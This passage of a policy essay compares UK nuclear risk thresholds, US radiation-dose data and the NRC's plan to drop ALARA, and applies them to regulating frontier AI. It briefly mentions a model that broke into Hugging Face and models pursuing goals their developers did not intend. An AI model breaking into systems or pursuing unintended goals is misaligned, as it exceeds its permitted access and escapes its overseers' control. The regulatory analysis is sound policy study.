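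The legal position may also be less clear than ONR suggests. In March 2026 the UK government summarised the case law as covering risks that are foreseeable and "not insignificant", but didn't put a number on "insignificant". If a court considered a one-in-a-million risk insignificant, the duty might end at about the level of risk at which inspectors stop pressing for reductions.

### Basic Safety Levels and Objectives

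ONR's inspectors use nine numerical targets, some for radiation doses and others for accident frequency. Each has a Basic Safety Level, which marks the edge of the unacceptable region, and a Basic Safety Objective, which marks the edge of the broadly acceptable region.

ONR expects any new plant to meet the Levels. Two of them are also legal limits on a person's yearly radiation dose, 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public. An old plant that exceeds one of the other Levels may keep running only if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to do so later. Otherwise ONR considers shutting it down.

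The Objectives tell inspectors when to move on. ONR derived the one for the public's dose in normal operation from HSE's figure of one death in a million a year. Radiation specialists conventionally assume that harm is proportional to dose, with a 5% chance of fatal cancer for each sievert (1,000 millisieverts), although the evidence for this at low doses is disputed. Dividing the risk by the harm per sievert gives the dose:

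0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

A plant meets this Objective if nobody outside it receives more than 0.02 millisieverts in a year, which is a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight.

The same conversion gives a worker at the legal limit of 20 millisieverts a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is HSE's ceiling for workers. But an Objective doesn't always mark a risk that HSE would call broadly acceptable. The Objective for employees who work with radiation is 1 millisievert, which implies a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, fifty times the broadly acceptable figure.

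For accidents, the stopping point depends on how bad the accident would be. Under ONR's draft principles for 2026, inspectors would stop seeking further reductions in the risk of accidents that give someone off site a dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert if the plant would have fewer than one every 100 years. For accidents that give more than 1,000 millisieverts, the limit is fewer than one every million years.

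### How the Objectives became targets

An operator can meet the duty without meeting an Objective. If the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth, the operator may stop at 0.05 millisieverts, or at any other level below the legal limit. Fingleton complains that operators treat the Objective as a target. An operator that does so spends money to get from 0.05 to 0.02 millisieverts whether or not the reduction is worth it.

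ONR partly agrees. One of its directors, Paul Fyfe, told MPs that a survey of ONR's culture had found people "looking for perfection rather than what is sufficient or good enough" (Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap*, 2026). He was describing the same habit in the organisation generally, not in its dose figures specifically.

Fingleton and the government also argue that 0.02 millisieverts is too low. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural radiation and medical procedures, and the average in Cornwall is 8.3 because of radon gas. Fingleton adds that nuclear operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses of 0.1 to 0.3 millisieverts.

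At 5% per sievert, natural radiation of 2.7 millisieverts a year implies a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is higher than HSE's ceiling for the public. If a company could justify a risk by pointing to a larger natural one, it could justify risks that HSE calls unacceptable, so the comparison with natural radiation is weaker evidence than it seems. The foreign figures are better evidence because regulators elsewhere had to weigh similar costs and benefits, though a dose that operators plan for is not quite the same as a dose at which inspectors stop asking questions.

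### Recommendation 6

Under Fingleton's Recommendation 6, the government would define which nuclear risks are tolerable and which are broadly acceptable. It would also direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".

The case for having ministers set the level is fairly strong, because how much risk people should accept in return for electricity is a political question and regulators can't count all the benefits. Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. An inspector can't take that into account when judging a filter, but a minister could when deciding what level of risk is tolerable.

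Treating every risk below the level as already ALARP is more questionable, because it creates a second threshold. Suppose the 1,000 neighbours most exposed to a plant's radiation each receive 0.01 millisieverts a year, and would each receive 0.018 without a filter that costs £800 a year to run. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, the filter prevents 0.0004 deaths a year. HSE doubles its value of preventing a death when the cause is cancer, which makes the filter's benefit worth about £1,070 a year. That is more than the filter costs, so the operator must keep it running.

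Under Recommendation 6, the operator could probably switch it off, because the dose would still be below 0.02 millisieverts and the inspectors would have to presume that the risk was ALARP. HSE's rule against relaxing controls wouldn't help, because its test is whether the risk is still ALARP afterwards, and the direction would require inspectors to presume that it was. The operator would have headroom of 0.01 millisieverts to use as it liked. If the government raised the broadly acceptable level to 0.1 millisieverts, the headroom would be nine times as large.

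An inspector might consider a filter's £800 price a strong and compelling reason to keep it on. But Recommendation 6 would require the inspector to justify that decision, whereas at present the operator has to justify switching the filter off.

Fingleton considered going further with a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would count as ALARP with no exceptions. He decided against it because he thought a direction would create a suitable presumption. An inspector can at least argue against a presumption. The direction would bind only the regulators and leave the wording of the 1974 Act unchanged, so in principle the operator's duty would continue. That might not matter much in practice if the regulator enforcing the duty is directed to presume that the operator has met it.

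The presumption also does little about the original complaint, that operators spend too much to get down to an Objective, because it helps only those who have already reached it. Raising the level of risk set by the Objective, or persuading inspectors that it isn't a target, would more directly help operators who are still above it.

At a nuclear site, it makes little difference whether the duty continues below 0.02 millisieverts a year. Even if 10,000 people each received that full dose every year, the expected result would be one death a century, and removing the risk entirely would be worth about £27,000 a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which sets the international approach, advises against adding up very small doses like this because the estimates are so uncertain. But the calculation suggests that an inspector's time is better spent elsewhere, and that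 an operator whose duty stopped at a second threshold could do little harm by letting doses rise to it.

### The unfinished definition

In March 2026 the UK government chose a softer version of Recommendation 6. It promised to appoint an independent expert panel to define the terms for the nuclear industry and report by June. The panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework, according to the government's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), a statement to Parliament. The government ruled out changing the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the assumption that harm is proportional to dose. Regulators would adopt the panel's advice "as appropriate". The government didn't commit to a formal direction, but it promised further action if the results fell short of what Fingleton had intended.

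ONR proposed new figures in a July consultation, before the panel had reported. "Regulatory Focus Levels" would replace the Objectives, raising the figure for the public from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts and the figure for employees who don't work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5. Once a plant meets these levels, inspectors "should not seek additional safety improvements", even if the operator could technically make some. Companies could choose their own measures of risk.

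At 5% per sievert, a dose of 0.1 millisieverts carries a risk of five in a million a year. Yet ONR's draft defines a Regulatory Focus Level as the edge of the broadly acceptable region, and still puts that edge at one in a million. ONR justifies the new dose by what instruments can measure in practice and by the doses around existing and modern plants, without any new estimate of harm. It also lowered the targets in 2006 without a new estimate of harm. Both changes may be sensible, but they make it harder to describe the stopping point as a level of risk that society has chosen.

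ONR planned to update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings. The risk definitions were still overdue when Wangmo reported on them in September, and the government does not appear to have published them since. ONR is open to revising the principles again if the definitions come too late for this year's edition.

### One in a million for everyone

The individual risk figure works fairly well for a power station because a limited number of people live near one, but it fails for a hazard that could reach everybody.

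Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone alive. Each person's risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, the same as the risk from household electricity that HSE used as its comparison. But with a world population of 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 a year

The figure of 8,000 deaths a year is an average. In almost every year nobody would die, but over a century there would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance that everybody did. A company whose product killed 8,000 separate people a year would impose the same risk on each individual, and no regulator would ignore it. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 4,000 expected deaths a year, yet under a rule like Recommendation 6, the developer could start from the presumption that it didn't have to adopt the safeguard.

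The individual figure is hard to justify by assuming that people would consent to the risk. If everyone would accept a one-in-a-million risk in return for what AI offers them, it isn't obvious why adding the risks together should change the answer. But people who accept a small risk of dying usually expect their children and their country to survive them, and they can't expect that here. Nobody has asked them, either, and many of the people exposed would get little of the benefit.

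### Societal risk

British regulators have already faced a version of this problem with accidents that could kill a whole neighbourhood. They use the term "societal risk" for the relationship between how often an accident happens and how many people it kills. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* records its solicitor's advice that judgments about gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

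HSE's main number is its 2001 limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. To apply this to accidents of other sizes at chemical sites, HSE assumed that an accident killing ten times as many people should be ten times rarer. It put the broadly acceptable level 100 times below the intolerable one. Nobody designed these assumptions for global catastrophes, but one can extend the arithmetic:

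| Deaths in one accident | Intolerable above (chance per year) | Broadly acceptable below (chance per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 80 trillion |

Every entry in the middle column works out at 0.01 expected deaths a year. The AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is therefore at 800,000 times the intolerable level, although it is broadly acceptable by the individual figure.

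This line counts one accident that kills 100 people as no worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Some people think a single large disaster is worse, and HSE's earlier method for chemical sites gave large accidents extra weight. HSE later preferred to use expected deaths because researchers had questioned the extra weighting. Extra weight for large disasters would only make the line stricter, so it wouldn't change the result for the AI system.

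ONR is stricter than HSE about large accidents. For accidents at one site that would kill 100 or more people through radiation, immediately or eventually, ONR's draft sets the upper level at 1 in 100,000 a year and the level at which inspectors stop seeking further reductions at 1 in 10 million a year. Both are a tenth of what HSE's line would give for 100 deaths.

HSE's enforcement policy was less strict than its numerical risk criteria. Under the withdrawn guidance, it would not force companies to reduce a risk that was "purely societally based", meaning one that was large in total but not for any particular person. Companies were to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and bigger ones when they replaced the plant. An AI regulator that copied this policy could not force companies to reduce the societal risks that worry people most.

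### A stopping point for AI

An AI regulator would therefore need a figure for total harm as well as one for the risk to each person. It would also have to decide which companies' risks to add together. HSE set its ceiling on risk to the public for each large plant separately, which makes sense because few people live near several of them, but any frontier AI developer could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone. If ten companies each ran a separate one-in-a-million risk of global catastrophe, the total would be about ten in a million. The regulator would have to divide an overall allowance among the companies or set each company's level low enough to account for the others.

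The bigger difficulty is measuring the risk. ONR lets its inspectors ignore very low risks only if "the estimation of risk is credible", and they must still examine the estimate and the arguments behind it. A reactor's operator can estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other equipment. Even so, HSE acknowledged that many experts considered the risks of nuclear power too uncertain to quantify. Nobody can credibly show that an AI model has less than a 1 in 800 billion chance of causing human extinction, or distinguish that chance from 1 in a million. If the regulator insisted on the figures in the table, it would have to either ban every frontier model or accept made-up numbers.

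When a hazard is high or an ONR inspector doesn't know enough about the risk, the inspector may focus instead on the hazard, meaning the harm that could happen if the protections failed. For the worst releases of radioactivity, ONR expects operators to show either that the release is physically impossible or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

An AI regulator could do something similar by asking what a model could do with its safeguards removed. If skilled outside testers with good tools and plenty of computing power found that the model couldn't seriously help anyone build a weapon or break into critical systems, the regulator could reasonably focus on other models. This would be a capability threshold, like those Google DeepMind uses to decide that a model's risk is acceptable. The tests would need a generous margin, since OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into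 Hugging Face. The regulator would also have to repeat them when a developer gave an old model new tools.

The regulator should use a risk threshold only to decide where to send its inspectors. A developer whose risk fell below the threshold would still owe the duty, so it would have to adopt any cheap safeguard it found. For a model that could contribute to a global catastrophe, a regulator could not currently be confident at any level that the remaining risk was too small to matter, so its inspectors would have to keep asking what else the developer could do.

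## Did the duty bring radiation doses down?

For decades, companies that use radioactive material have had a legal limit on each person's dose and a duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) below that limit. They also have to measure those doses, so radiation protection is the best long-run test of whether a duty that applies below the limit changes what companies do.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, has published workers' doses every year since 1969, most recently in *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*. Its reports give doses in rem. One rem is 10 millisieverts, so the American limit for workers, 5 rem a year, is two and a half times the British one. The collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, in person-rem. For example, ten people who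 each receive 0.1 rem have a collective dose of 1 person-rem.

### How an ALARA programme works

An ALARA programme usually starts with a dose budget. Before a reactor shuts down for refuelling, managers estimate the collective dose for the whole shutdown and divide it among the jobs. Planners then calculate each job's dose by multiplying the radiation level at the work site by the number of workers and the hours each will spend there.

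Suppose four fitters have to spend five hours each replacing a valve, in a room where the radiation level is 0.05 rem an hour:

0.05 × 5 × 4 = 1 person-rem

Lead shielding would halve the radiation level, and practising on a dummy valve would cut the work to four hours. The fitters would then receive 0.025 × 4 × 4 = 0.4 person-rem. Putting up the shielding would add 0.1 person-rem, because two people would each have to spend an hour at the full radiation level. The plan would save 0.5 person-rem overall, and the managers have to decide whether that is worth the cost of the lead and the practice.

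During the job, the fitters wear electronic dosimeters that show their dose and sound an alarm if it gets too high. If doses rise faster than planned, a supervisor can stop the work. Afterwards, the managers compare the actual dose with the budget, investigate any difference, and use what they learn to plan the next shutdown. They also consider bigger improvements, such as using robots or chemically cleaning radioactive deposits from pipes.

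### Fifty years of American doses

The figures below cover all commercial light-water reactors, the type that supplies American nuclear power. They count only workers with a measurable dose.

| Year | Reactors | Output as a share of capacity | Exposed workers per reactor | Average dose per worker (rem) | Collective dose per reactor (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 24 | 61% | 616 | 0.94 | 582 |
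| 1980 | 68 | 60% | 1,181 | 0.67 | 791 |
| 1983 | 75 | 59% | 1,142 | 0.66 | 753 |
| 1993 | 108 | 75% | 888 | 0.27 | 244 |
| 2004 | 104 | 93% | 672 | 0.15 | 100 |
| 2014 | 100 | 93% | 708 | 0.10 | 71 |
| 2024 | 93 | 93% | 560 | 0.09 | 53 |

Between 1983 and 2024 the collective dose per reactor fell by 93%. The number of exposed workers at each reactor halved and their average dose fell by 86%, so operators didn't lower the average by spreading the same dose over more people.

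Operators may have spread the dose over more workers in the 1970s. From 1973 to 1980 the average dose per worker fell by 29%, but the number of exposed workers at each reactor nearly doubled and the collective dose rose by 36%. An individual limit can encourage this, because a company can comply by sending in a second worker when the first reaches the limit. The collective dose is therefore a better measure of whether operators reduced the harm.

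The averages in the table are somewhat too low because they count a contractor who works at three plants as three people. The NRC's corrected average fell from 0.304 rem in 1994 to 0.137 rem in 2024.

### Could the limit explain the fall?

An average dose of 0.137 rem is less than 3% of the legal limit, but the limit would explain part of that gap even without the duty. If nobody may exceed 5 rem, the average will always be lower, and a careful company will also leave a margin in case something goes wrong, as the American paper mills did with their pollution permits.

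In 2024 no reactor worker received more than 3 rem, and 99% of those with a measurable dose received less than 1 rem. Fear of breaking the individual limit of 5 rem gives a company little reason to reduce doses that are already so far below it. Yet the collective dose per reactor fell by 74% from 1994 to 2024, while the limit stayed the same.

When the NRC revised its rules in 1991, it decided not to adopt the stricter limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended, an average of no more than 2 rem a year over five years. Reactor workers' doses still fell well below that limit.

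The 1991 revision also lowered the limit to 5 rem a year for some workers, who could lawfully receive up to 12 rem in a year until operators had to comply with the revision in 1994. But this change came too late to explain much of the fall in doses. In 1985, nine years before the deadline, only 15 of about 200,000 workers at facilities reporting to the NRC received more than 5 rem.

The timing also weakens the case for crediting the legal duty. The older rules said only that operators should keep workers' doses as low as reasonably achievable, and the 1991 revision made this compulsory. Nearly three-quarters of the fall since 1983 had happened by 1993. The NRC had been pressing operators to apply ALARA for years by then, so the principle may have helped lower doses before it was binding. But it is hard to argue that doses fell mainly because companies faced punishment for not reducing them.

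### Fewer repairs and shorter shutdowns

Doses were also unusually high in the early 1980s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators had to make many safety modifications, and workers had to enter radioactive areas to install them. According to the NRC, special maintenance accounted for 35–45% of the collective dose before 1987 and contributed less than routine maintenance after that. Doses would have fallen once this work was finished, even if nobody had tried to reduce them.

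One way to allow for this is to measure the fall from 1978, the last full year before the accident, when the collective dose per reactor was 497 person-rem. The fall to 2024 is still 89%.

Shorter shutdowns are a more serious rival explanation. Workers receive most of their dose while a reactor is shut down, because that is when they open, inspect and repair it. The River Bend plant in Louisiana was shut down for 148.5 days in 2023, and its workers received 293 person-rem. In 2024 it didn't shut down at all, and they received 27 person-rem. Operators also lose revenue every day a reactor is shut down, so they would want shorter shutdowns even if radiation were harmless.

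American reactors produced 59% of their capacity in 1983 and 93% in 2004, so much of the fall in doses between those years probably came from running the plants better. That explains little of the fall after 2004, because reactors again produced 93% of their capacity in 2024, yet the collective dose per reactor had fallen from 100 person-rem to 53. The mix of reactor types hardly changed, though some of the plants that closed in between may have had higher doses than the rest.

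Better water chemistry probably helped too. Water flowing through a reactor picks up tiny amounts of metal from pipes and valves. The metal becomes radioactive in the core and then settles elsewhere in the system. Changing the water's chemistry, or using parts that contain less cobalt, reduces the amount of radioactive material near maintenance workers.

The duty may deserve credit for some of these causes, because cleaner water and quicker repairs are among the things an ALARA programme is supposed to produce. They are separate from the duty only if operators would have adopted them anyway, as they largely would have with shorter shutdowns. The duty is a more likely explanation for lead shielding around a valve, which costs money and generates no electricity.

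Competition between plants may also have helped bring doses down. The NRC ranks plants by their collective dose over three years and uses the rankings when deciding how many hours of inspection each needs. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, also compares plants' doses and sets goals. A plant at the bottom of the rankings has a reason to improve even if its doses are far below the legal limit. In practice, this pressure is close to a continuing duty to reduce doses, though an industry could rank its plants without having such a duty.

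In March 2026 the NRC took the long decline as a sign that operators were applying ALARA successfully. It also mentioned the completed Three Mile Island work and programmes through which companies share ways to reduce exposure, but it didn't estimate how much each had contributed.

### Workers outside nuclear power stations

Industrial radiographers use radioactive sources to check welds. They have the same 5 rem limit as reactor workers, and their employers have the same ALARA duty, but they have no refuelling shutdowns and had no Three Mile Island modifications to finish. Their average measurable dose was 0.53 rem in 1993 and 0.50 rem in 2024. Over the same period, the average dose for reactor workers fell by about two-thirds.

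The duty therefore doesn't reduce doses by itself. Radiographers often work at temporary sites such as oil platforms, where they have little to shield them and conditions change from day to day. In 1995, the average dose for radiographers who moved between sites was more than five times that for those who worked in one place. A reactor operator controls its own building, repeats the same jobs every year or two and can afford specialists to plan them. Measures that are "reasonably achievable" for the reactor operator may not be for a small radiography firm, or inspectors may find the firm harder to supervise.

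Workers who make nuclear fuel are a more favourable comparison. Breathing in uranium at fuel factories accounts for most of the radiation dose that American workers in the reporting industries receive from material inside their bodies. This internal dose fell from a total of 1,170 person-rem in 1994 to 103 in 2024, or by 91%, and reactor shutdowns did not contribute to the drop. Part of the drop may reflect a change in calculation rather than lower exposure, since the NRC has let some companies adopt newer methods of calculating the dose from inhaled material.

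Regulators around the world adopted ALARA, so there is no country without the duty to use as a clean comparison. British doses also fell, enough that nuclear inspectors lowered their targets in 2006. On this evidence, the duty probably explains a good share of the decline at American reactors since about 2004 and a smaller share of the much larger decline before that. It seems to work best where the employer controls the workplace and somebody publishes the results.

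An AI regulator would struggle to meet this last condition. A reactor worker's badge gives a number that everyone accepts and managers can add up. If an AI developer reported that its risk had fallen by 93%, nobody could check whether its models had become safer or its estimates more optimistic.

### The linear no-threshold model

The case for reducing doses below the limit rests on the linear no-threshold model, the usual assumption that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. At a risk of 5% per sievert, a dose of 1 rem (0.01 sievert) carries a 0.05% chance of fatal cancer. On this assumption no dose is completely safe, so every reduction has some benefit.

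Researchers can't easily test this because cancer is so common. The NRC notes that about 20% of Americans are expected to die of solid cancers. If 10,000 workers each received 1 rem, about 2,000 of them would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 40. The model predicts 5 extra deaths, too few for a study of that size to detect.

Critics of the model point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, so small doses may do less harm than a straight line implies. Some even believe that low doses are good for people, a theory called hormesis. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions, based partly on this theory, to drop the model and ALARA and raise the workers' limit to 10 rem. It rejected them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis.

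Large recent studies mostly support the model. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes two ongoing studies of radiation workers, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study. Their results so far support a linear relationship between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. A 2020 analysis cited by the NRC concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the legal annual limit for workers.

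The model doesn't make ALARA endless, though people sometimes argue that it does because there is always some risk left to remove. The benefit of removing that risk shrinks in proportion to the dose, so any sensible cost test will eventually rule out further reductions. Doubts about the model reduce the expected benefit but don't eliminate it. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that small doses are harmless should value a reduction at half the usual amount.

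### The proposal to abolish ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, saying they lacked a sound scientific basis. The order was part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The NRC (2026) announced its response on 1 July, and Chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was "raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety".

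The NRC's proposed rule removes ALARA but keeps the linear model, since no agreed alternative is ready for use. The agency objects mainly to how people have applied ALARA. It says that companies and inspectors have pursued reductions to very low doses "without a reasonable stopping point", adopting any measure whether or not it was worthwhile. It adds that companies spend widely different amounts to avoid the same dose, generally much more than its own guidance suggests, and that a vague duty makes inconsistent enforcement more likely.

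In its place the NRC proposes a "graded approach", in which a company must take more precautions as expected doses rise. It is still developing the guidance, but Nuclear News gives these steps as its example:

| Expected dose in a year | Precaution |
|---|---|
| 0.1 rem | Radiation training |
| 0.5 rem | Monitoring of each worker's dose |
| 5 rem | Formal extension of the annual limit |

*NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) says the first two steps reinforce existing requirements. The extension is a larger change because it would let a worker receive up to twice the annual limit in a year, provided the five-year average stayed within that limit. At present a company needs special arrangements or an exemption to allow this.

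None of these steps directly requires a company to reduce a dose. The NRC defines the graded approach as a way to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit, which makes it a form of threshold compliance with extra warnings as doses approach the limit. A company could also argue that a measure costs too much for the dose it would prevent. Zhang reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost.

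At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that figure comes to $10.4 million for each death prevented, with no disproportion factor. The fitters' shielding and practice, which would save 0.5 person-rem, would be worth $2,600. Under ALARA, a company that could get them for $2,000 should have paid for them. Whether it would have to under the new rule depends on the final wording. If companies must adopt every measure that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem, most of the duty would survive, with a clear stopping point. If they can only use the figure to justify doing nothing, a company below the limit could leave the shielding out.

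The NRC could have addressed its complaint about the missing stopping point more directly by publishing the figure and keeping ALARA. It considered clarifying the principle but concluded that this wouldn't solve the problem for good. The dose data give some reason to doubt that the problem is as bad as the NRC says. The collective dose per reactor has stayed between 52 and 65 person-rem since 2016, which is roughly what one would expect if operators had found a stopping point. They might still be spending more and more without reducing doses further, but the NRC's estimate of the savings suggests otherwise.

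### A small saving and an uncertain cost

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.53 million a year. That figure includes savings from relaxed reporting and other changes unrelated to ALARA, and it covers many licensees besides power stations. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings were "quite small" and could disappear if workers wanted more pay for higher doses.

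The NRC values radiation exposure at $5,200 per person-rem, so an extra 1,833 person-rem a year would cancel the industry's saving. That is about 20 person-rem for each of the 93 reactors, which would raise the average from 53 to 73, roughly its level in 2014. The change would therefore do more harm than good if it merely undid the last ten years of improvement.

Nieh doesn't expect major changes at existing reactors, and the NRC says companies may keep their present programmes. He thinks the main benefit would go to companies designing small new reactors, which would know more clearly what they have to build. If he is right, the yearly estimate may miss much of the benefit. But these companies also have the most freedom to leave shielding out, because they haven't built anything yet.

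The proposal would loosen the rules further for the public. Operators must normally keep the public's dose from releases of radioactive material below a threshold, which would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC calculates that this would raise the extra risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04% to 0.09%. An operator that exceeded the new threshold would have to consider corrective measures, but if they cost too much, it could propose a higher threshold for itself, up to just under the public limit of 0.1 rem. The operator would then be choosing its own threshold, much as AI developers do.

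Specialists disagree about the plan, though they often object to parts of it rather than the whole. Bahadori approves of ALARA in principle but agrees that people have consistently misinterpreted it. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports a graded approach but would give workers individual dosimeters at 0.1 rem instead of 0.5. She worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, and that extending the annual limit makes little sense without considering a worker's lifetime dose. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for the change, according to Zhang. One of its scientists, Chanese Forté, said in a press release that regulation should follow evidence, not the wishes of the executive branch or companies that stand to profit.

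The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the facilities it oversees, without first consulting the public. The NRC took comments on its own proposal until 31 August. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported in July that the NRC expected to finish the rule in the coming months. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, described the agency in late August as still preparing the change.

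### What would happen to the headroom?

If the NRC goes ahead, the change will be close to an experiment on whether the duty keeps doses down. Reactor workers' doses are far below the limit, and the agency would remove operators' duty to keep them there while leaving the limit unchanged. When McDermott asked whether doses could rise towards the limit, the NRC cited its remaining standards and industry practice.

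A rise in collective dose would suggest that the duty had been holding it down and that operators were now using the headroom. Researchers would need to compare years with similar amounts of shutdown work, and probably several of them, because the average already varies by a few person-rem from year to year. A rise to 73 person-rem would stand out, as would an increase in the number of workers with high doses, since only 17 reactor workers received more than 2 rem in 2024.

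Flat doses would be harder to interpret. Costs, lawsuits and industry rankings might be enough to keep doses low, or the effects of old shielding and habits might just last a long time. In the second case, the difference would appear first at the new reactors. Comparing their dose per unit of electricity with that of existing plants would help, though a new design may have lower doses for other reasons.

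The proposal could also spoil the experiment, because companies would no longer have to report some of their monitoring results below a minimum dose. If the NRC set that minimum at 0.5 rem, 94% of the reactor workers with a measurable dose in 2024 could be missing from the record. A company could then let a worker's dose rise from 0.1 to 0.4 rem without changing the published figures.

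## Should the law state a broad duty or precise rules?

A country that wanted AI developers to keep reducing risk would still have to decide how much detail to put in the law. The core of the British duty is the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", and inspectors and courts work out what it requires at each workplace. Legislators could instead list the required measures in advance.

Legal theorists call a broad law of this sort a standard, in contrast to a rule. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know before they set off how fast they may go. A ban on careless driving is a standard, because a court decides afterwards how much care the road and the weather called for. (Technical standards, such as those written by engineering bodies, are something else, and often consist of rules in this sense.)

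Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or regulator settles the content of a standard when it applies the law to what they did. As Kaplow explained in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), this is a separate question from how detailed the law is. It is also separate from whether a company may stop reducing risk once it reaches a set line:

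| | The company may stop at a line | The company must keep reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Keep the risk acceptable | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Precise | Keep each worker's dose below 5 rem a year | Adopt every measure that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem avoided |

A legislature that wanted an ALARP duty without the vagueness could therefore write something like the last entry. But it would need a unit of harm that everyone can measure, and AI, unlike radiation protection, doesn't have one.

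### The cost of deciding in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to research the right answer in advance, while standards cost more to use, because companies pay lawyers to predict what they require and courts have to examine each case afresh. The case for a rule grows stronger the more often the same situation recurs, since lawmakers pay for the research once and everyone can use the result.

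Suppose a government wants developers to test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. Researching and drafting a precise testing rule costs £5 million, after which following and checking it costs £10,000 a model. A general duty to test adequately costs only £500,000 to draft, but lawyers, expert witnesses and the occasional court case bring the average to £200,000 a model. The number of models at which the two cost the same is:

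(£5,000,000 − £500,000) ÷ (£200,000 − £10,000) = 23.7

The rule costs less than the broad duty once it covers 24 models. If developers together release 20 models a year, the rule has to stay useful for about 14 months to be worth writing. A speed limit easily passes this test because it applies to millions of journeys and rarely needs revision.

On this reasoning, frontier AI is a poor candidate for precise rules. There are only a few developers, so each rule covers few cases. The cases also differ. One model runs only on its developer's servers, another is free to download, and a third is used only inside the company but does much of the company's research. A rule that suited all three would be long, and some of its clauses might apply to only one model. A test that was demanding when officials drafted it may also be useless a year later.

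A standard can also turn into a rule over time. Once a court has decided that a particular safeguard was reasonably practicable for one developer, others in the same position know that they need it, which saves them the expense of arguing the point again. But this requires enough decided cases, and with so few developers, cases would accumulate slowly.

Kaplow's comparison leaves out considerations that matter more for AI than for driving. Drafting costs of a few million pounds are trivial compared with the harm a frontier model might do, so lawmakers should care mainly about which approach gets developers to take the right precautions. Kaplow also assumes that regulators can find out what precautions cost. A developer knows its own costs better than officials do, and it has a reason to exaggerate them if the duty excuses it from very expensive measures.

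Deciding what the law required only after a catastrophe would also be a bad way to prevent one. The British nuclear regime avoids this problem without writing every requirement down in advance, because inspectors apply the broad duty to each plant's safety case before the plant can operate. A regulator could do the same for each new AI model. The developer would learn before release what the duty required for its model, but the regulator would need enough skilled staff to make these assessments.

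### The case for precise rules

Breaching the British duty is a crime, so it is only fair that companies can tell what they must do to comply. Under a precise rule, the owner of the chemical plant would have known in advance whether it had to buy the £50,000 sprinkler system.

Precise rules also make it easier to treat companies alike. Under a broad duty, two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether a filter was worth its cost, and a developer that got the stricter inspector would feel cheated. Breaches of a precise rule are easier to prove, too. An inspector can usually tell from the records whether a developer ran a required test, but deciding whether the developer could reasonably have done more takes experts, many of whom work for developers. And an official enforcing a fixed requirement has less room to make concessions when a powerful company complains.

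Some of the best evidence for precise requirements comes from the US Navy. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. In 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board, after a faulty pipe joint let water into the engine room.

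Within 54 days the Navy had set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which has written requirements for a submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. The Navy has to keep each vessel certified throughout its life. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. By 2011 the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under the programme.

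SUBSAFE deals with a narrow, well-understood danger, that of water getting into a submarine and the crew being unable to recover. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Companies have been defending computers for decades, and RAND has set out levels of security that a rule could refer to. Nobody could yet write a complete list of requirements for preventing a model from pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

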